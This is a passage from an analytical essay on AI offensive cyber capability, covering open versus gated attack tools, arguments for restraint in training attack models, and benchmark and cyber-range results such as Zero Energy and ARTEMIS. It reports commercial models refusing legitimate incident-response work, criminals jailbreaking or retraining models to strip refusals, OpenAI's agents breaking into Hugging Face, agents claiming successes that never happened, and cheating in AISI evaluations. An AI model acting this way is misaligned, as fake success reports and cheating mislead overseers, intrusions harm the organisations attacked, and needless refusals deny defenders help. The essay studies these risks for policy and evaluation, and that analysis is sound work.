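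Some of these tools already have users outside universities. In a week-long trial of CAI, an open framework, people with no security background reported six vulnerabilities to bug bounty programmes, and professionals reported four more. *CAI* (2025) presents this as evidence that CAI makes security testing more accessible to beginners. The trial had no comparison group without CAI, so it can't show how much the tool helped. Villager, from a Chinese red-team project called Cyberspike, appeared on the main public library of Python software in July 2025. A former player in hacking competitions uploaded it, according to The Hacker News (2025).

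### Secret tools leave most defenders untested

Joshua Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that defenders were losing long before AI. Saxe has worked in security for many years, and whenever an employer ran a penetration test, the testers succeeded "to an alarming degree". Companies know about far more weaknesses than they have staff to fix. Saxe hopes each engineer might eventually direct a hundred agents that find and repair flaws, but thinks most of the software needed for this still has to be invented. Inventing it, Saxe argues, requires giving the best models to as many kinds of defender as possible, including students and hobbyists. Saxe points out that graduate students and professors did much of the early work on fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program unexpected input until it fails.

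CAI's developers also appeal to fairness, arguing in *CAI Fluency* (2025) that such tools should be available to the whole community, "not just well-funded private companies or state actors". They accuse AI companies of understating what their models can do in security, and think an open framework lets everyone check those capabilities. Red Hat adds that defenders who can't study open models may not understand the tools attackers use.

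Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that in an open project, many people can share the work of confirming a flaw, telling the right people and distributing the fix, whereas only the vendor can repair a closed product. This is a good argument for open software and shared defensive tools, but a project can be open even if the tools for attacking it are not.

An open agent might be the only way the booking company can afford to test its website against attack. No access programme would test the site, but one of the company's programmers could run an agent against a copy of it for a few dollars.

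Happe and colleagues reply that such agents favour attackers in the short term, even if they eventually give more people access to good defence. The booking company has to fix the flaws its agent finds, while a criminal running the same agent needs only one company that hasn't fixed its own. Saxe disagrees, arguing that if attackers had been short of new flaws to exploit, AI should already have caused a visible surge in break-ins, and Saxe sees none.

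Saxe's point is reasonable for the models people could already use, but it is weaker evidence for releasing the strongest ones, because developers had restricted those models during the period Saxe describes. Saxe also says that people had the same fears about Metasploit and were wrong each time, although its history can't show whether it did more good than harm.

### Gatekeepers and the European complaint

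A company that can admit only some defenders has reason to start with large organisations. Andrew O'Shei (2026), a developer and lecturer, accepts in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that this gives important vendors a useful head start. But those vendors depend on open-source projects whose maintainers can't afford corporate security contracts. O'Shei worries that these maintainers will face a stream of machine-found flaws without having the same tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given money or credits to open-source security, which helps, but the companies choose the recipients.

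Foreign governments also object to selective access. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview were mostly American, and by May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access. Large American banks could use the model to look for weaknesses, but European banks couldn't. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, said that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power" (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". Her Czech colleague Markéta Gregorová wanted it "at any cost and as quickly as possible", Agence Europe reported.

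Anthropic had some grounds for caution. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the company may have wanted the best outside testers and the smallest risk of a leak. Britain's AISI had a record of testing models, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The White House also opposed wider access. But OpenAI was offering its own cyber model to European authorities and businesses at the time, so a developer could evidently choose differently.

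Anthropic's position changed in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* added that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of everyone using shared servers, so it turned both models off worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one. The EU had to negotiate with Washington as well as with Anthropic.

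Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). ENISA waited longer for Mythos 5. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency had the model and was testing it (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). That was about three months after selected partners got it and five months after Project Glasswing began. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including Astra.

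Most of the European politicians were asking to join the chosen group or to build a European equivalent, which is different from asking Anthropic to publish its model. Giving ENISA access partly met their demand but left them dependent on the United States, which could order another suspension. An open-weight model would remove that dependence, since no government can switch off a copy that a European bank already holds.

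### Refusals can stop honest work

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, but these refused to process the attack records. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this would usually take days.

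In *Secure Everything*, the pseudonymous writer xlr8harder concluded that attackers get around controls and that defenders "are the ones who hit the guardrails." On this view, American safeguards push defenders towards whichever capable open model they can find, regardless of who made it.

The incident is strong evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate work at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence about attack simulators, because Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion and didn't need a model to attack anything. It also doesn't show criminals evading safeguards, since the agents were OpenAI's own. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an emergency.

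Vetted access could solve much of the same problem. OpenAI's Blue tier and Anthropic's Defense Access both cover incident response. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, and the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several systems over a weekend. So a company would have to apply before it needed help, and small companies rarely plan that far ahead.

Refusals also hinder criminals. Check Point Research (2026), which follows criminal forums, found early in the year that criminals were investing in models they could run themselves to avoid commercial restrictions. Those models still worked less well for them, so most productive criminal use relied on commercial models. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have an independent model, secretly used commercial models together with open-source tools. Determined attackers did go elsewhere, but they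 often ended up with worse models or used deception to get back to the commercial ones. Refusals hinder them less as open models improve.

### Inspection and confidential networks

Some organisations can't let an AI company see the data a test exposes. For example, the records Hugging Face analysed contained passwords the intruder had stolen, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the records never left them. A hospital could test a confidential network the same way.

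An open tool that calls a gated model doesn't provide this privacy, so the argument applies only to open weights and to closed models that the developer agrees to install on the customer's premises. Even then, a forty-person company may not be able to afford a computer that can run a large model.

Hugging Face also argues that security teams should be able to examine an agent's rules and logs instead of trusting a vendor. It recommends limiting agents to specified actions and requiring a person's approval for certain steps. That approval means little unless the reviewer understands what the agent did. Most of the benefit comes from an open scaffold and good logs. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't explain the agent's actions, because nobody can read parameters as a programmer reads code.

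One drawback, according to Happe and colleagues, is that attackers can also read an open tool, find its safeguards and remove them. They concede that keeping the code closed offers less protection than it once did, because AI models are getting better at reconstructing how closed software works.

### Criminals have taken an interest

HexStrike AI is an open tool that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security programs. Its developer intended it for red teams and bug bounty hunters, but in September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals were trying to use it against newly announced flaws. The Hacker News (2025) relayed Check Point's warning that automatic retries would make such attacks succeed more often. The title of ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025) is stronger than its evidence, which consists of discussions on criminal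 forums soon after the tool's release. Those discussions show interest and intent but don't establish how many break-ins followed.

The evidence about Villager is even weaker. Straiker, an AI security firm, counted more than 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that the tool could follow Cobalt Strike from legitimate testing into widespread criminal use. But the downloads could have come from students, companies or criminals, and Straiker's warning was about what could happen.

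By 2026, open attack tools had a confirmed victim, Thailand's finance ministry. Happe and colleagues report that the automated intrusion there used an open-source scaffold. One case can't show whether the intruder would have failed without the scaffold, particularly since a general coding agent can compete with many specialised tools. It does show that attackers, as well as defenders, use open attack tools.

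### Nobody can recall a released model

If a gated model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. Copies of an open-weight model will remain on other people's computers, so nobody can withdraw it. This permanence worries critics of open release, but European banks would value it because nobody could take the model away from them.

Retraining can remove a released model's safeguards and also make it more skilled. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* lists several open models that researchers have trained further for attack work. One of them, PrivEx-LLM, succeeded 95.8% of the time at gaining greater control of a simulated machine it had already entered. Defenders can likewise adapt an open model to an unusual network, but a developer who publishes a model has to consider what its most capable user could turn it into.

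The case for openness is therefore strongest for tools that call gated models and for open-weight models that add little to what attackers can already get, and weakest for a new model that attacks much better than anything criminals have. Among the advocates of openness, Saxe would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence justified it, and Hugging Face advises against agents with nearly full autonomy.

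A restriction is also easier to reverse than a release. The US government reversed its restriction on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. This is a good reason to delay the release of an unusually strong attack model, though much of the harm from waiting falls on defenders who don't have access.

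## The case against training specialised attack models

A developer that thinks an attack model would be too dangerous to release can decide not to train it. Supporters of restraint want developers to avoid deliberately adding offensive skill, reduce it where they can, and stop training when their safeguards fall behind. Happe and colleagues supply much of the argument for this position, but they would accept models with offensive skill if developers kept the parameters closed and checked who used the models.

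### Why attackers might gain first

Restraint makes most sense if a new attack skill helps attackers sooner than it helps defenders. Happe and colleagues think AI agents will probably have this effect in the short term. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. They argue that even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper.

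Attackers can also give their agents more freedom. Shahriar and colleagues classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems by how much they do without human approval. They rated 39 offensive systems (83%) as fully autonomous, but only 5 defensive ones (14%), and they attribute the gap partly to differences in acceptable risk. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a server can leave a hospital without its records, so people insist on approving such steps, whereas a criminal loses little when an attack fails. But these systems come from research papers, so the counts reflect what researchers chose to build, not what criminals and companies use.

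The same survey reports that HPTSA, a team of AI agents, exploited website flaws it had not been told about for roughly $24 each, against an estimated $75 for a human expert. Another system, MalGEN, generates malware, and its makers presented it as a platform for defensive research. About half of its samples got past every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. On the restraint view, the makers' good intentions matter little because a criminal could use the same output.

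Happe and colleagues also raise the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody has the data to judge its effects, and by the time the data exist, people have settled into practices that are hard to change. A cautious developer would hold off on training attack models now and train them later if the danger turned out to be small.

### The comparison with dangerous biology

In 2011, two laboratories reported making bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year, and the US government introduced extra review for what it called dual-use research of concern.

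Happe and colleagues apply this idea to penetration testing. They propose that before anyone publishes a new attack model, a review board should judge how easily it could spread. The most dangerous models would need precautions like the safety levels of biological laboratories. For example, a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should run only in isolation and not be published openly. They would also have journals ask authors whether attackers or defenders gain more from their work, and whether anyone could undo the release.

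They point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse, whereas using or copying an existing AI model costs very little. This makes the case for caution stronger in security than in biology. But the comparison has a weakness that matters more for restraint. The flu researchers could have declined to do the particular experiments that gave a virus a dangerous trait, but a developer has no such experiment to decline if its model picks up attack skill while learning to write software.

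### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI used its two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in to better isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It imposed another hold, pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's parameters. This work stayed on hold until it complied, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra itself on 3 September,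 27 days after the announcement.

OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work when its safeguards lag. But OpenAI used the delay to make Astra safer to train and release, not to reduce its ability to attack. It also kept offering specialised models. Axios noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber came out days after OpenAI announced the delay. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because OpenAI was more worried about Astra, the general-purpose model. It had found that specialised training improved GPT-5.6-Cyber on some tasks, but not enough to make it Critical.

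### Attack and defence share many skills

Declining to train attack skill is easiest if developers can leave it out without making a model worse at other things. The 2025 report on differential access gives reason to doubt this. It pairs five offensive skills with defensive ones:

| What an attacker does | What a defender does |
|---|---|
| Researches a target | Monitors threats and the organisation's own systems |
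| Writes malware and attack tools | Writes and automates security tools |
| Operates general and security-specific tools | Operates security tools and controls |
| Stays hidden during and after an attack | Detects intruders and responds to them |
| Gets in through software flaws or by deceiving people | Writes safer software and fixes flaws and bad settings |

The overlap between attack and defence skills is uneven. Looking for a flaw in the booking company's website is the same work whether the aim is to fix the flaw or use it. Hiding from the company's staff and detecting an intruder draw on related knowledge, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Deceiving an employee has little in common with writing safer software.

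Shahriar and colleagues found that 60 of the 113 security systems they surveyed (53%) had capabilities that were directly offensive or broadly dual-use. They conclude that attackers and defenders draw on the same capabilities. The count shows that overlap is common, but not that it is unavoidable, because researchers often build dual-use systems on purpose. The count may also understate the overlap between the models themselves, because a system's tools and permissions can limit it to defence even when its underlying model could attack.

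Some attack skills seem easier to separate than others. In the same survey, 52 papers dealt with finding flaws and 50 with exploiting them, but only 2 with keeping access after a break-in and 3 with getting data out. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers have ethical concerns about work on the last two, and that models struggle to stay hidden for long periods.

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, has more direct evidence in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra averaged 100% success on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%, so Astra's other advances apparently did little to help it avoid detection. The whole set had only 22 tasks across three areas, so the evasion scores are based on only a few.

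Skill at finding flaws is much harder to remove because, as Zhuo and colleagues argue, it comes with the ability to reason about code. A model that couldn't recognise a dangerous flaw would also be more likely to introduce it when writing code for ordinary programmers.

### Specialised and general models on the same tests

Three tests help to show how much specialised training adds:

- **ExploitGym** gives an agent a known flaw and checks whether it can write an exploit that runs code of its choosing. The original test has 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.
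- **ExploitBench** also asks for a full exploit, but only for flaws in V8. It is harder because it leaves more of the browser's protections on and tells the agent less about the flaw.
- **FrontierCyber**, which Irregular runs, sets a security goal on current software or hardware. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the agent may need to find a zero-day.

OpenAI also has two internal tests in which a model looks for flaws in a software project and reports them. One focuses on new flaws and how accurately the model judges their severity. In the other, the model receives an open-ended request to find vulnerabilities in code with a known flaw, and earns credit for a good report.

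| Test | General model | Cyber-specific model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 300 turns | GPT-5.6 Sol better | GPT-5.6-Cyber worse |
| New flaws and their severity | GPT-5.6 Sol worse | GPT-5.6-Cyber better |
| Discovery and report writing | GPT-5.6 Sol better | GPT-5.6-Cyber worse |
| ExploitGym | Astra 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% |
| FrontierCyber, 288 challenges | Astra 96 solved | GPT-6 Cyber 90 solved |

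GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, also beating Sol. But on ExploitBench, Sol did better and used fewer tokens, although Sol's lead shrank when OpenAI allowed 600 turns instead of the usual 300. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost the report-writing test because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Better exploits wouldn't make up for that at the booking company, whose programmers need a clear report more than they need an exploit. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber won the test on new flaws, where the score also covered the write-ups, so specialised training didn't make its writing worse on every test.

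GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra by 6.1 percentage points on ExploitGym but solved six fewer FrontierCyber challenges. A gap of six in 288 could easily be due to chance. Specialised training seems to have helped with turning known flaws into exploits, but made no clear difference to attacks on real products.

The differences between generations of general models are much larger. On an earlier set of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed V8 flaws, and Astra again did far better than Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in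 every completed run on the institute's most difficult simulated network so far, while Sol succeeded in none.

This pattern began before Astra. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles used in hacking competitions. The November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was built for coding.

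OpenAI's best argument for specialised training comes from results on real software, but these don't isolate the effect of the extra training because OpenAI doesn't report what Sol would have found with the same time and expert help. OpenAI staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, at least five in a popular mobile operating system and more than 400 in the kernel of another operating system. An early customer, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, reported that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional effort.

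### How much comes from offensive training?

By a rough estimate from the ExploitGym scores, one generation of general progress contributed at least 1.7 times as much as specialised training did. Astra, a general model, scored 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had specialised training. GPT-5.6-Cyber had itself beaten Sol, so the gain from Sol to Astra must have been larger than 10.3 points. Specialised training then added 6.1 points to Astra's score.

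Specialisation may have added even less than 6.1 points. If Astra refused any of the tasks, or if OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber on a later version of Astra, part of the gain came from something else. But 6.1 points would be about 55 more working exploits on the original set of 898 flaws, a real advantage for anyone who attacks widely used software.

Astra's gains may not all be a by-product of better coding, since a developer can include security exercises in a general model's training without calling the result a cyber model. Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example of general progress improving cyber skills, because Anthropic didn't specifically train it for cybersecurity. It wrote working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, more than any other model, and GPT-5.5 came next with 120.

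For someone who asks a model for help, refusals matter more than either kind of training. With its filters removed, Sol completed 2% of OpenAI's requests for advanced attack work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. If the newer models behaved the same way, and each completed request worked as often as their attempts on ExploitGym, 100 requests would produce about one working exploit from Astra with its refusals, about 40 from Astra without them, and about 46 from GPT-6 Cyber. Removing refusals would then account for almost nine-tenths of GPT-6 Cyber's gain over Astra with its refusals.

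That calculation combines tests of different things and is only an illustration. It also assumes that the user doesn't try to jailbreak the model. A criminal with a good jailbreak would get more than one exploit from the ordinary model, so removing its refusals would make less difference. Someone who stole the ordinary model's parameters could train the refusals away, after which the two models would differ only in skill.

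### What restraint could achieve

Refusing to train cyber-specific models would have done little to limit the exploit skill available in 2026. Astra, which was not a specialised cyber model, came out 24 days after GPT-5.6-Cyber and scored higher on ExploitGym. A rule against specialised models would have blocked GPT-5.6-Cyber but not Astra. A rule based on test results would have applied to Astra. OpenAI's Critical threshold works roughly this way, although it delays a release rather than forbidding it.

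Such a policy could still prevent some harm. A cyber-specific model is trained to comply with cyberattack requests, so a person who takes over an approved account doesn't need a jailbreak. Without such a model, the account would be less useful to them. But a developer can also remove refusals from a general model for approved users, as Anthropic does, and a stolen account would then be almost as useful. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the refusals for everyone, and penetration testers would lose most of the help they now get.

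Evasion is a better skill to leave untrained. Irregular's small test suggests that models don't get better at it through general progress. If that's right, a developer that declines to train it may be withholding something attackers can't easily get from the next coding model. Ordinary penetration tests would lose little, since the owner usually knows about the test and nobody needs to hide. Red teams would lose more, because a simulator that can't avoid detection could show the booking company which flaws let an intruder in, but not whether its staff would notice a careful one.

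Pausing general training would affect the larger source of attack skill, but it would also be far more disruptive, because it would delay everything else the model is for. A developer acting alone can't stop its rivals. Open-weight models are only months behind, and their users can train them further for attack work.

People outside the laboratories can also add attack skill without training a model, by building a scaffold around an existing one. Removing the part of HPTSA's scaffold that coordinates its agents cut its success rate on a single attempt by a factor of 13. A developer that leaves attack skill out of a model's training has no control over what others build around that model.

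## How well AI attackers perform in cyber ranges and live networks

ExploitGym and ExploitBench give a model one known flaw at a time. An intruder at the booking company would also have to get from the website to the server behind it, find a login that works elsewhere on the network and reach the patients' data, recovering from mistakes on the way. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do all of this by itself. AISI has published range results for models released between August 2024 and November 2026. The earliest completed fewer than two steps of a 32-step attack, while the latest repeatedly took over a network that its builders had tried to secure.

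### How a range test works

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts as an intruder who has just gained access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. Its goal is full control of the network, and the designers divided the route to that goal into 32 steps.

The security firm SpecterOps helped design and build AISI's early ranges. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, each of the firm's ranges has a known route to the goal, based on attacks its staff have carried out for real clients. A known route guarantees that the agent can finish and lets testers record how far a failed attempt got, but it also means that the designers put the weaknesses there on purpose.

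AISI lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It runs each model several times, often ten, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It reports the average number of steps completed and the share of attempts that reached the goal. In its most recent range test, AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Such results apply to a vetted customer with few restrictions, a thief with a stolen copy of the model, or a criminal with a very good jailbreak, but not to an ordinary customer.

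Testers also need evidence independent of the agent's own account, since Peng and colleagues found that most of the open tools they compared reported successes that never happened. The consulting firm Booz Allen therefore uses network traffic and the machines' own logs to score agents on its range, as it explains in *The Offensive Frontier*. Even then, an agent may reach the goal by cheating, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

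### Why isolated puzzles are not enough

No model could solve AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI uses another set of self-contained tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculated the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for this length at 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI couldn't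 tell by how much, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt and the set had no harder ones.

A puzzle also puts the agent directly in front of the flaw. In a network, the agent has to find the weak machine among many, remember what it learned hours ago and notice when a plan has failed. Small error rates compound over a long attack. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish only about 19% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need a success rate above 98% on each step. Real agents do retry, so errors hurt them less than this calculation implies, but test results still show a gap between single tasks and whole attacks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. In Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer scenarios, it averaged 59%, up from 27% for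 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Seven models on two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attacked The Last Ones and a smaller range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system and requires seven steps to complete.

With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

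This matters for uplift because buying more tokens takes no skill and costs little. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a full run cost about $85 with Opus but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps therefore contain more than half the work, so a step count overstates how close a model is to finishing. The human times are also rough, as AISI later estimated that the same attack would take an expert 20 hours.

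Models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, meaning two saved versions of the same model, and they gave different results. The table shows how these compare with the earlier models and with GPT-5.5:

| Model | Average steps of 32, The Last Ones | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
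|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | Never | Never |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | Never | Never |
| Opus 4.6, up to 100 million tokens | 16 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The earlier checkpoint was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and its average run got as far as the best run of any model in the seven-model comparison. It failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the office computers that lead to the industrial equipment. AISI therefore couldn't judge how it would have handled the equipment.

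AISI concludes from the newer checkpoint's results that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The Cooling Tower result supports this, since no model had completed that range before. The rise on The Last Ones from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten is weaker evidence, because chance could easily produce a gap that large.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing almost all of The Last Ones, so AISI needed a harder test. That range had no defensive tools and nobody monitoring it, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had said that success there showed only that a model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

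### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows networks for the company's corporate, management and research work. Their protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on each machine.

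The builders did not deliberately leave a way in, so they could not be sure the range could be solved. An agent started on its own machine with a connection to the network but no login. Its only guidance was to gain administrative control of the research network and prove it by retrieving one protected secret.

AISI published these results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
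|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most of the headlines were about that run, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median is a better guide to what an attacker would spend. AISI spent five months building the range. Some coverage compared the five hours with that figure, which doesn't indicate how long a human attacker would need.

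The models' results differed far more on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones. Sol had nearly mastered The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, while both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they finished. The median cost fell by about 60% between the two Astra models, which OpenAI released less than three months apart.

According to the technical report, which Zorz quotes, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, because they invented and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The progress of such models changes the risks for every organisation, according to NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*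 (2026).

### How far the result carries over to real networks

The range's builders misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login, but they were effectively in the position of an intruder with a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence of what a model can do inside a hardened network, but poor evidence of whether it can get in. Testers often start from a foothold on purpose, since real intruders can get one by deceiving a single employee. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

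Zero Energy also had no person or AI model watching for signs of an intruder, though the software on each machine could block an attack automatically. A competent security team might have noticed strange activity during the 15 hours of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and disconnected the machine it came from. I think this is the most serious gap, because we don't know whether the model would have finished against such a team. It matters less for the booking company, which has forty staff and probably nobody watching its systems overnight.

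The range lacked some protections for technical reasons. AISI turned off a group of Windows features that protect login secrets, among other things, because they didn't work well in a simulated network. The machines also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The missing updates made the range less secure than it could have been, but not unrealistic, because many real companies are at least that far behind.

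The network was small and had no cloud services, forgotten old machines or real users. An attacker therefore had fewer ways in than on most company networks, but could find its way around more easily. AISI admits that a network without cloud services is unusual today.

The goal was also narrow. The agent had to retrieve only one secret, so it could stop at the first route that worked, but the owner of a real network would want to know about the other routes too. The agent also didn't have to steal large amounts of data, stay in the network for weeks or damage anything, so the test didn't measure how well it would do these things.

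Other limits suggest that the models could do better than they did. AISI calls the results a floor because a better scaffold (supporting software), a larger budget or a human helper might improve them. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A test by Booz Allen shows how much the scaffold can matter. The firm set 18 models, half of them American and half Chinese, against a defended company network without scaffolds. Only Claude Mythos got all the way through, even without a stolen login to start from. Booz Allen then gave the model in 15th place a scaffold, and it matched the leader (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). A model's failure in a range is therefore weak evidence that people couldn't use it in an attack.

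GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy are still impressive. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding every time, so Astra's true rate there is probably higher. The owner of the booking company wanted a simulator that would find a serious hole nine times in ten. Astra may well meet that standard in a network like Zero Energy, but her network is quite different, so she can't assume it would do as well there.

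### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and seven AI agents look for flaws in a large university's real network of about 8,000 machines. One agent, the team's own scaffold ARTEMIS, divides the work among many smaller agents and checks their findings before reporting them.

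ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. Other agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

The agents' main advantages were searching the network systematically and pursuing many leads at once, which is valuable in a network of 8,000 machines. But they raised more false alarms than the people did, and they struggled with programs that require clicking on a screen.

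The study fills some of the gaps in AISI's ranges. It took place on a university's working network, with real users and years of accumulated clutter. ARTEMIS also had to find as many flaws as it could, which is closer to what a system's owner pays for than finding a single secret. However, the university's staff knew about the test and allowed some activity they would otherwise have stopped, so the study, like AISI's ranges, can't show whether an agent could continue its attack once defenders tried to stop it. The professionals worked for about ten hours, while a penetration test often takes a week or more. There were also only ten of them, so a different group might have changed the ranking.

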